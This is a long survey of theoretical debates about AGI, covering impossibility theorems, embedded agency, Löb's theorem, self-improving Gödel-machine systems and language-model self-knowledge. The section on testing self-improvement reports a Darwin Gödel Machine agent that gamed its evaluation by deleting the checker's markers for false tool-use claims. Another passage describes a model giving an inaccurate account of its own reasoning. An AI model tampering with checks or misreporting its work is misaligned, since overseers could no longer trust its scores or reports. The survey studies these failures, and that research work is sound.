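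The central theorem is that no claim of AGI holds for every choice of tasks. The proof uses one task the agent does well and one it does badly. The agent can count as general if only the first task ever comes up, but not if only the second does.

The theorem is correct, but it proves little. By the same argument, nobody is physically fit in an absolute sense, because a champion swimmer may be a poor runner. The theorem is mainly useful as a reason to ask people who announce AGI which tasks they mean and how often the system may fail, so that the claim is meaningful and can be tested. The tasks people care about are also far from an arbitrary selection, since they share physics, languages and many human purposes.

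Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy generality, but the proof relies on a larger one. If the definition lets an agent fail 5% of the time, the proof works by replacing slightly more than 5% of the mix with a task that the agent always fails. An agent that began with a failure rate of 1% would still qualify as general if only 4% of the mix were replaced.

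Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, a relative of the halting problem, to argue that no program can read the code of any agent and always decide correctly whether it is general. Even if this is right, someone might still prove that a particular agent is general. Rice's theorem also covers programs that may run for ever. An agent with a fixed time budget has to stop, so an evaluator could check whether it can do a finite list of tasks by running it on each one.

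### Is it intractable to learn from human behaviour?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have proved that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by machine learning, whichever method they use. They concluded that the problem is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

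The argument is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in various situations. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program of limited length that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would, though she doesn't have to find one every time she tries.

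"Slightly" means that the margin over chance may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power, such as 1/*n*² for a situation that takes *n* bits to describe. At that rate, if *n* is 100 and only one of two possible behaviours is human-like, choosing it 50.01% of the time would be enough.

The proof is a reduction, meaning it shows that a fast solution to Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver gets a source of examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and must work out which of two cases it has been promised. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no fast method can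 always tell the two cases apart, even though they are so different.

Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method. She can give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as though they were records of human behaviour. She runs it several times, tests each resulting program on fresh examples and keeps the best one. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. Ingenia could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but that problem has no fast solution, so her learning method cannot exist.

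Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like in casual tests but fails in an enormous number of situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way of making the pieces and joining them would be a fast way of making the whole.

The proof is weak at the step where Ingenia presents the examples as if they were human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects that a method might work well on real human behaviour but fail on the strange data in Perfect-vs-Chance. The reduction needs a method that works on any data that a computer can generate quickly. So the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn all such data, and computer scientists have known something similar since Leslie Valiant's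 work in 1984.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, although neural networks learned to do that in 2012. It would even apply to telling dark images from bright ones. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with either task without changing the proof.

Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. For example, a person playing chess nearly always makes a legal move, which alone rules out most conceivable data. Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Ingenia such favourable conditions. But they also required her method to work on data no human would produce, which makes her problem harder than the real one in that respect, so the bound doesn't follow.

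Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm. On that argument, records of their behaviour would include things that nobody can learn from examples, such as the output of a good encryption method. But people have small working memories and use pen and paper for long calculations, and a learner that can see the written steps has an easier task. If the records leave out both the steps and the secret key, the learner will fail, but so would any person in the same position.

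Other theorems about learning have the same limitation, as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out. It describes a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that, for a network with just two hidden units and one output, deciding whether any setting of the weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete. This means that no known method is fast in every case. Engineers can still train much larger networks, and do so every day, because the examples they use are not the worst possible ones.

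*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published the objection in 2026. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures were intractable for any physical process, either something astronomically unlikely happened here or the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong. This argument gives good reason to doubt that producing minds is intractable in general. It is weaker evidence about Ingenia's method, because evolution didn't work by copying examples of human behaviour.

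Being human-like is also different from being generally intelligent. Ingenia's program has to do what people would do, whereas a general system has to reach its goals. An AI system that solves a mathematical problem no human expert has been able to solve is behaving very differently from a person, but nobody would call that a failure of intelligence. Even a correct version of the theorem would therefore limit imitation more directly than it limits AGI.

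### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is impossible because of the limits of mathematical models, not computing time. Their argument, which updates a book they first published in 2022, is that computers can only run models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of the human organism and its surroundings. Both are complex systems, which keep evolving, exchange energy with their environment and never settle into a fixed set of possible states.

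The central technical idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once turns $100 into $90, a fall of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds starting from $100, the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,000, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has 52 cents.

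Machine learning developers measure a model's errors on sample data to estimate its future errors. The usual mathematical guarantee for this estimate assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems are non-ergodic and keep producing situations outside that distribution, so the guarantee never applies to human life. They conclude that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence.

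The argument is right that the guarantee fails, and anyone who relies on a model in a changing world should worry about that. But this shows only that success isn't guaranteed. Proving that AGI is impossible would require showing that every possible learner does badly when conditions change, which the argument doesn't do.

A non-ergodic process can also be easy to learn. In Peters's gamble, a learner could estimate the odds from a few hundred rounds and see that betting everything is a mistake. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each time gains 12.5% or loses 10%, so over many rounds their wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, but it still shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

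The theory of universal agents supports the same point. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI's optimality requires a computable environment, but not an ergodic one or one whose rules stay the same. In the earlier example, the agent recovered after one failed pull when the two levers swapped. This shows that changing conditions are not a barrier in principle to learning from experience, although AIXI can't run, so it doesn't show that a real machine would cope.

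Landgrebe and Smith deal more successfully with two common replies. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They answer that such a network may exist even if no training method can find it. The second is that a computer could simulate a brain, since a brain is a physical system. They answer that a simulation would need the exact state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure.

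Both answers are sound, but AGI needn't involve a simulated brain. IBM's engineers built a machine that beat Kasparov at chess without modelling his brain. More importantly, Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as responding well to new situations without preparation, and they accept that human brains do this. They are materialists, so on their own view a finite physical object can do it. A brain does not contain a complete model of itself or of society. If people can manage with partial models that they keep correcting, Landgrebe and Smith need another reason why a machine couldn't.

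They do give one such reason, that much human skill operates below consciousness and no suitable training data could ever exist for it. That might be true of some skills, but it is a claim about what data people can collect, which mathematics alone can't settle.

Landgrebe and Smith also make the testable prediction that machines won't cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token sequences, while a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains at most about 10^13 of them. Most long requests are therefore exact sequences that don't appear in the training data, and language models routinely answer them.

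New results are better evidence, because a model can't have copied an answer that nobody had written. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. AI also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system.

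A defender could fairly reply that mathematics and software have fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a political crisis, but this replaces the original prediction with a narrower one about which kinds of novelty machines can handle. Landgrebe and Smith grant that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. They dispute much of the evidence from benchmarks, but say that flawed benchmarks wouldn't prove AGI impossible.

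### Learning to predict as an approximation to the ideal

The opposing theoretical case starts from a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, an efficient code can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Pretraining raises the probability the model gives to the actual text, so it also reduces the number of bits needed to store that text using the model.

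Solomonoff's method is ideal in that it can exploit any pattern a program could describe. Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining a very large network on internet text can be seen as approximating universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale.

A network can behave as though it were listing hypotheses and updating their weights without actually doing so. Suppose its training data come from many coins, half fair and half trick coins that always land heads. Among the sequences that begin with two heads, 80% come from trick coins, so the next toss is heads 90% of the time. A learner that starts with equal weights on the two kinds of coin would calculate the same 90%. A network trained to predict well will also learn to answer 90%, because that gives the best score on the data. Theorists call this amortised inference, since the network does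 the heavy computation once, during training, and can then answer quickly.

In principle, the same training method extends from coin flips to data from every kind of program. Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that such training could approach Solomonoff's predictor in the limit, and results suggesting that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. On this view, a general agent would be a broadly trained predictor with planning and search added, which is roughly how engineers build agents from language models today.

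This approach also suggests where a suitable inductive bias could come from. A theorist who uses Solomonoff's method has to choose a universal machine, and a bad choice can ruin an agent. A developer can instead collect data from as many interesting sources as possible and let training shape the network's inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because the data come from the real world and not from an even mix of all possible worlds. Legg's theorem doesn't rule it out either, because the data can also supply the complexity that the theorem requires. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg co-wrote, makes this argument.

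More computing power alone isn't enough. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better expectations about where to look. The approximation also requires a network large enough to represent a good predictor and training that can find it. No theorem guarantees that today's methods will meet both conditions for the whole range of tasks people care about.

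It is also unclear how well current agents supply the planning half of the recipe. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to plan internally, or the harness may do part of the planning, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each contributes. They see no fundamental theoretical barrier to taking the present approach well beyond human level, but they say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. Current models are still clearly weak at continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning, and the theory doesn't yet show whether more training of the same kind would fix these weaknesses.

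## Why is it hard for a system to reason about and improve itself?

Goertzel's 2007 remark was about systems that reflect on themselves as well as adapt. The theory of universal agents offers little on reflection because Hutter defined AIXI as though it stood outside its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who watches a screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is running their own mind.

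None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI, so it never considers that something in the world might rewrite its program. A robot that reasoned this way could predict that its rewards would stop if a rock crushed its computer, but the robot could not predict that it would stop choosing actions.

### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent "embedded" if it is part of the world it reasons about. The paper contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold every possible version of the game in his head, work out where each sequence of button presses leads, and choose the best one without thinking about his own brain. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same materials, so she can break, and she can also improve herself.

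Emmy can't hold a complete model of her world. Suppose she is a robot with a trillion bits of memory. An exact record of the world would need a trillion bits just for her memory, which is part of the world, and more for everything else. A compressed description might fit, since the laws of physics and a starting state could be fairly short. But she would still have to work out what follows from them, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that she might manage this only very roughly.

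A model inside the world can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. An agent faces a similar problem when people or other agents react to its predictions.

These limits undermine the method of learning that AIXI relies on. The method starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out the wrong ones, which works well if the true world is on the list. Suppose instead that a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second kind, and each tail halves them. With ten more heads than tails, the learner is over 99.9% sure of the second kind. Eventually there will be ten more tails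 than heads, and the learner will be just as sure of the first kind. It will keep switching between the two for ever.

Having only false hypotheses is less of a problem for prediction than for action. A learner that mixes several such hypotheses still predicts almost as well as the best of them. If the best hypothesis began with a weight of 1/1,024, the learner's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 10 bits, no matter how many predictions it makes. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the known guarantees for AIXI's *actions* all assume that the true world is among the hypotheses.

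Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct fix, which is to let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else, as though one program generated the whole history. They proved that this predictor can fail to learn a very simple world in which the reward just copies the agent's last action. The failure requires an uncomputable series of actions chosen to mislead the predictor, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a series. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any computable world that has no randomness. Whether this also works for worlds with randomness is an open problem.

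### Löb's theorem

An agent that reasons about itself by formal proof faces a further obstacle, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb discovered in 1955. It applies to any system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P itself. A consistent system therefore cannot establish that all its own proofs are reliable, because it can prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway.

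A short argument for the theorem uses Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Adding "P is false" as an axiom gives a larger system that can prove the original system has no proof of P. The original system has no proof of P exactly when adding "P is false" to its axioms creates no contradiction, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the larger system must be inconsistent. Since assuming that P is false leads to a contradiction, the original system can prove P.

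Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses wrongly because of this theorem. It can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its only goal is money. It first spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x* dollars, and if I take the $10, I get *y* dollars". If it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

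Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this about its own code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

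Giving the agent more time to think only makes the mistake more certain. Experience doesn't correct it either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never finds out what would have happened. The mistake arises because the agent uses ordinary "if" statements to compare actions when it can prove which one it will take. Demski and Garrabrant consider how an agent should reason about actions it won't take to be an open problem.

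### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent runs a reactor and acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

An agent that builds a successor can't check every decision the successor will make, because the successor is meant to think of things the agent can't. The agent has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only when it has proved an action safe, so whatever it does will be safe. This argument assumes that any action proved safe from their shared axioms really is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe, so it would have to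 do all the successor's thinking in advance.

The agent *can* approve a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose level 0 is a set of basic axioms, level 1 adds the assumption that everything provable at level 0 is true, level 2 adds the same assumption about level 1, and so on. An agent at any level above 0 can approve a successor one level down, but an agent at level 0 can't approve any successor. Starting at level 100 therefore allows 100 replacements, but each new version can prove less than the one before, even if its hardware is much faster.

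Dropping the demand for a proof altogether causes a different problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its future self for no reason can put off a task every day, because it is always confident that it will do the task later.

People fall somewhere between these extremes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone driving to a new city, who plans the route but not each step they will take on foot, and trusts their future self with the details. Nobody has a full mathematical theory of such trust. The results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

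### Partial answers and their costs

Self-reference also causes trouble between agents. As *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains, two players who know each other's programs have good reason to run them to predict each other's moves. But if each program simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid the regress in *Reflective Oracles* with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could. Their oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it. A program could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite, so the oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a program that asks the oracle which of its two possible outputs, 0 or 1, is more probable,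 and then produces the other one. The oracle must give each answer half the time. The two outputs are then equally probable, so neither answer is wrong.

With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underrated. One reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate this agent's behaviour more and more closely, which nobody has shown for standard AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computing power and knows every consequence of its beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it leaves unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement.

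Real agents don't know every consequence of their beliefs. Someone can know the definition of π without knowing its trillionth digit. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who accepts some axioms also accepts everything that follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant add that no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. If a learner starts with inconsistent probabilities and simply updates them on each new proof, its beliefs may swing back and forth without settling.

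*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) offers a replacement that treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays $1 if it turns out to be true. Classical theory requires prices that allow nobody to make a certain profit, whereas logical induction requires only that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If a fast trader could exploit a price of 30 cents for "this digit of π is a 7", the price has to move towards 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digit. The paper also proves that a reasoner of this kind comes to trust its own later probabilities, which partly avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because this trust requires confidence rather than proof. The algorithm is computable but much too slow to use, and most of its guarantees have no stated limit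 on how long they take to hold.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory to groups of agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. The main difficulty was finding a list of hypotheses that contains the true world, including the agents in it. If player 1's policy isn't on player 2's list, one can add it. But the longer list may change player 2's best policy to one that isn't on player 1's list, and adding that may change player 1's policy again. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a set of predictions that stays consistent when every agent uses it, so the revisions can stop.

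An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two identical copies play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets none. In classical game theory, defecting is the rational choice because it earns a player 1 or 2 more points whatever the other does. The embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. Philosophers still dispute whether cooperating is rational here, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

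The theory offers no practical way to calculate these predictions, but Meulemans and colleagues see a counterpart in neural networks trained on records of agents that predict each other. Such a network answers after a fixed amount of computation, without simulating other agents, so it avoids an infinite regress, though its answer may be wrong.

### Rewriting only after a proof

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving system based on proof. It starts with an ordinary program for its task, which could even be AIXI*tl*, and searches for proofs while that program runs. Its axioms describe its hardware, the resources computing uses, its environment and its goal. The machine replaces its own code only when it has proved that switching now will bring more expected reward than carrying on. Carrying on includes looking for something even better, so the proof must also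 show that switching now is better than waiting. Any part of the code can change, including the part that searches for proofs.

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. A designer would have to supply accurate axioms about the environment, but a general system is supposed to cope with environments its designer didn't foresee. Proofs that a large program will do better in a messy world are also extremely hard to find, if they exist. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, calls both the Gödel machine and AIXI*tl* "physically infeasible".

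Even with unlimited time, a system that accepts only proven improvements would miss some real ones. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with a simple score, in which a program gets 1 point if it eventually stops and outputs a 1, and 0 otherwise. A new program is an improvement only if it scores 1 and the old one scores 0. But the old program may score 0 because it runs for ever, and watching it run can never confirm that it won't stop. A proof can settle some of these cases but not all of them, so the system rejects infinitely many real improvements.

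No automatic check can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. Moser and colleagues prove this by constructing a program that runs the check on itself. If the check approves the program, the program outputs 0, so the approval was a mistake. If the check rejects the program, the program outputs 1, so it was a real improvement. Adding randomness to the check doesn't help. Keeping the check's code secret makes such a program harder to find, but the program still exists.

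Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a single decision this result is close to Rice's theorem. The result has limited practical importance because the proof covers every possible program and allows each one unlimited time. Either half of the requirement is also easy to meet alone, since a check can avoid approving bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything.

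In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses similar mathematics to reach a broader conclusion. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving, and which is therefore narrow, can be permanently certified as safe.

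The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support so broad an inference. It rules out a single method that works for every self-modifying program and every safety property, but a particular property of a particular program can still be provable. Suppose a system can rewrite everything except a small filter that checks all its output and blocks one dangerous command. The system can keep learning for ever, and an engineer can still prove that the command will never pass the filter. Gumbau Mezquita would say that protecting the filter makes the system less general, but the loss is small.

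### Testing instead of proving

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's goal but replaces proof with testing. The system maintains a growing archive of coding agents, all built on the same language model. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, usually one with a high score or few descendants. That agent looks at records of its failures, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even with a mediocre score, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one later.

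After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tested tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, while the original agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that generated several solutions and chose among them. Versions of the experiment without the archive, or without self-modification, made less progress.

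The system improved its harness, but the language model's parameters, the procedure that chose which agents to modify, and the tests that scored those agents stayed fixed. People supplied the model and decided what counted as better. The system therefore falls far short of a machine that can rewrite any part of itself, although doubling a score this way is still a substantial gain.

Later work loosened some of these limits. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's test score poorly predicts how much its descendants will improve, so they judge an agent by its descendants' scores as well as its own. Suppose one agent scores 40% and its descendants 41% and 42%, while another scores 35% and its descendants 45% and 50%. Their search would build on the second agent, even though its own score is lower.

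Hyperagents, a direct successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, contains one agent that does the tasks and another that rewrites the first agent's instructions. The second agent can also rewrite its own instructions, so the method of improvement is no longer entirely fixed. But the system still depends heavily on its underlying language model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tried Hyperagents with three open models, including the very capable DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three produced only empty or broken changes, so the experiments had to use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A system may therefore need considerable ability before it can start to improve itself.

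Moser and colleagues explain that their impossibility proof does not apply to real tests, which have a time limit and a finite number of candidates. The program that causes the problem in the proof has to run the whole check inside itself. Because the check includes running each candidate up to the time limit, the program can't finish in time and fails. Within these limits, a check that tries every candidate finds an improvement whenever there is one.

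The improvement is only in the measured score, however, and the true score can move the other way. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that shows this. With ten tasks, the original program solves all of them, but too slowly for the time limit. Each new version solves one more task quickly and gives up on another one completely:

| Version | Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
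| Tasks solved within the time limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tasks solved with unlimited time | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Each version passes the check despite being worse than the one before. Moser and colleagues built this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the decline.

A self-improving system can also exploit a test more directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run software tools. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the checker used to detect false claims.

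Some changes a system makes to itself cause damage later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a conflict between performing well now and being able to learn later. An agent that keeps expanding the range of patterns it can represent may eventually stop learning anything from feedback. For example, twenty yes-or-no corrections can come in about a million combinations. An agent flexible enough to fit every combination will fit the one it receives, but that gives it no reason to prefer either answer to a twenty-first question. Its current test scores might not show the problem.

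These systems avoid several of the formal obstacles by giving up proof. Löb's theorem doesn't restrict the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the system judges its successor by the number of tasks it solves, without trying to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. It also avoids the mistake about the $5 note, since it learns what a change does by making it. But it is still an embedded agent that can't foresee everything a new version will do, so it has to run the new version to find out. This is acceptable only where mistakes have minor consequences. A broken coding agent wastes some computing time, but a broken controller for a real reactor could do great harm before anyone rejected it.

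### What language models know about themselves

A system could choose better changes to itself if it knew how it works and where it goes wrong, but a model's account of how it works can be incorrect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from what people write, which gave it no access to its own method.

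In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey then looked for cases in which a model does have such access. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injection when there hadn't been one. When it succeeded, it often reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own output.

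This is good evidence that some self-reports depend on real internal states. But a success rate of 20% is far too low for an engineer to rely on, and noticing an artificial disturbance is easier than explaining how one solved a problem. Lindsey found that the most capable models he tested did best, and the experiment is more than a year old, so newer models may do better.

The other kind of self-knowledge is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests discourage it. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction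 is 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

OpenAI published results for two of its models with the paper, from a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about as many right answers but only a third as many wrong ones, so it clearly had some ability to detect when it lacked the answer. But when it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time, so this ability was far from reliable.

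### AI that does AI research

An AI system can speed up AI development without understanding or rewriting itself, by working on other models much as human researchers do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents work as researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

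This is a stronger result than a coding agent that improves its own tools, because the agents had to devise methods that changed how other models behave. The result depended on failures that people had already identified and could measure, so the agents could try an idea, check the score and try again without needing a general theory of what makes a model better. Research is harder to automate when nobody has a good measure of success, and a high score can be misleading for the reasons Moser and colleagues describe.

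Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun", but they take seriously the possibility that better AI will speed up research, which would produce still better AI sooner. They distinguish this from ordinary exponential growth, where the doubling time stays the same. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Nothing physical can grow like that for long, and Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow growth well before then, though they say nobody knows at what point.

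## Does progress on narrow tasks add up to general intelligence?

The founders of AI wanted to build machines with general intelligence. When this proved harder than they expected, most of the field turned to particular tasks, and many researchers assumed that the solutions would gradually add up to a thinking machine. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that popularised the term AGI, Pennachin and Goertzel accept that this is partly true, but less so than people commonly believe.

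Some evidence supported the assumption that progress on narrow tasks adds up to general intelligence. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), Goertzel remembers being impressed as a teenager by a program that played checkers better than he did. Tasks that seem to require general intelligence in people often turned out to need only simple algorithms. He could see why some researchers came to see human intelligence as a "grab bag of narrow tricks", in which case collecting enough tricks would produce general intelligence.

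By 2007 Goertzel had concluded that progress on narrow tasks wasn't adding up to general intelligence. He says people in the 1960s expected programs like Deep Blue, the mathematics software Mathematica or Google's search engine to be big steps towards machines that can really think. Such programs became useful tools and taught researchers something, but he doesn't count them as steps towards general intelligence. One likely reason is that a narrow program keeps its knowledge in a form that other programs can't use. Deep Blue's method of scoring a chess position doesn't help with planning a journey. Getting twenty such programs to work together might also require 190 translators, one for each pair.

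Pennachin and Goertzel add that the best way to build one part of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. They doubt that engineers can build the parts separately and join them at the end, but they don't object to specialised parts. People rely on specialised brain circuits for vision, language and social life, and Pennachin and Goertzel expect any AGI with similarly limited resources to be specialised too.

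### The integration bottleneck

In 2012 Goertzel blamed the lack of AGI on weak hardware, scarce funding and what he called an "integration bottleneck". He had run into the hardware problem himself. His self-organising pattern-recognition programs of the early 1990s led to nothing practical, and he wondered whether they were too small. His next system, Webmind, was meant to run across many computers on the internet, but the technology of the late 1990s couldn't support it.

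Fast computers would not remove the integration bottleneck, which is the difficulty of getting parts that work on different principles to support one another closely. Goertzel calls this support cognitive synergy. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, he and Monroe define it using combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities that also ruled out full planning for the approximation of AIXI. Processes have cognitive synergy if, when one faces such an explosion, another can generally solve the problem without facing one itself. For example, a memory of a similar problem might leave a planner only a few sequences of actions worth trying.

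Parts that work well alone can also fail when combined. Suppose a robot has to cross a large maze. Its memory system draws a map of 1,000 passages, 10 of which don't exist, so it scores 99% on its own test. Its planner finds the shortest route on any map it receives, so it scores 100% when tested with a correct map. But when the planner uses the memory system's map, the shortest route can run through a passage that doesn't exist, and the robot gets stuck.

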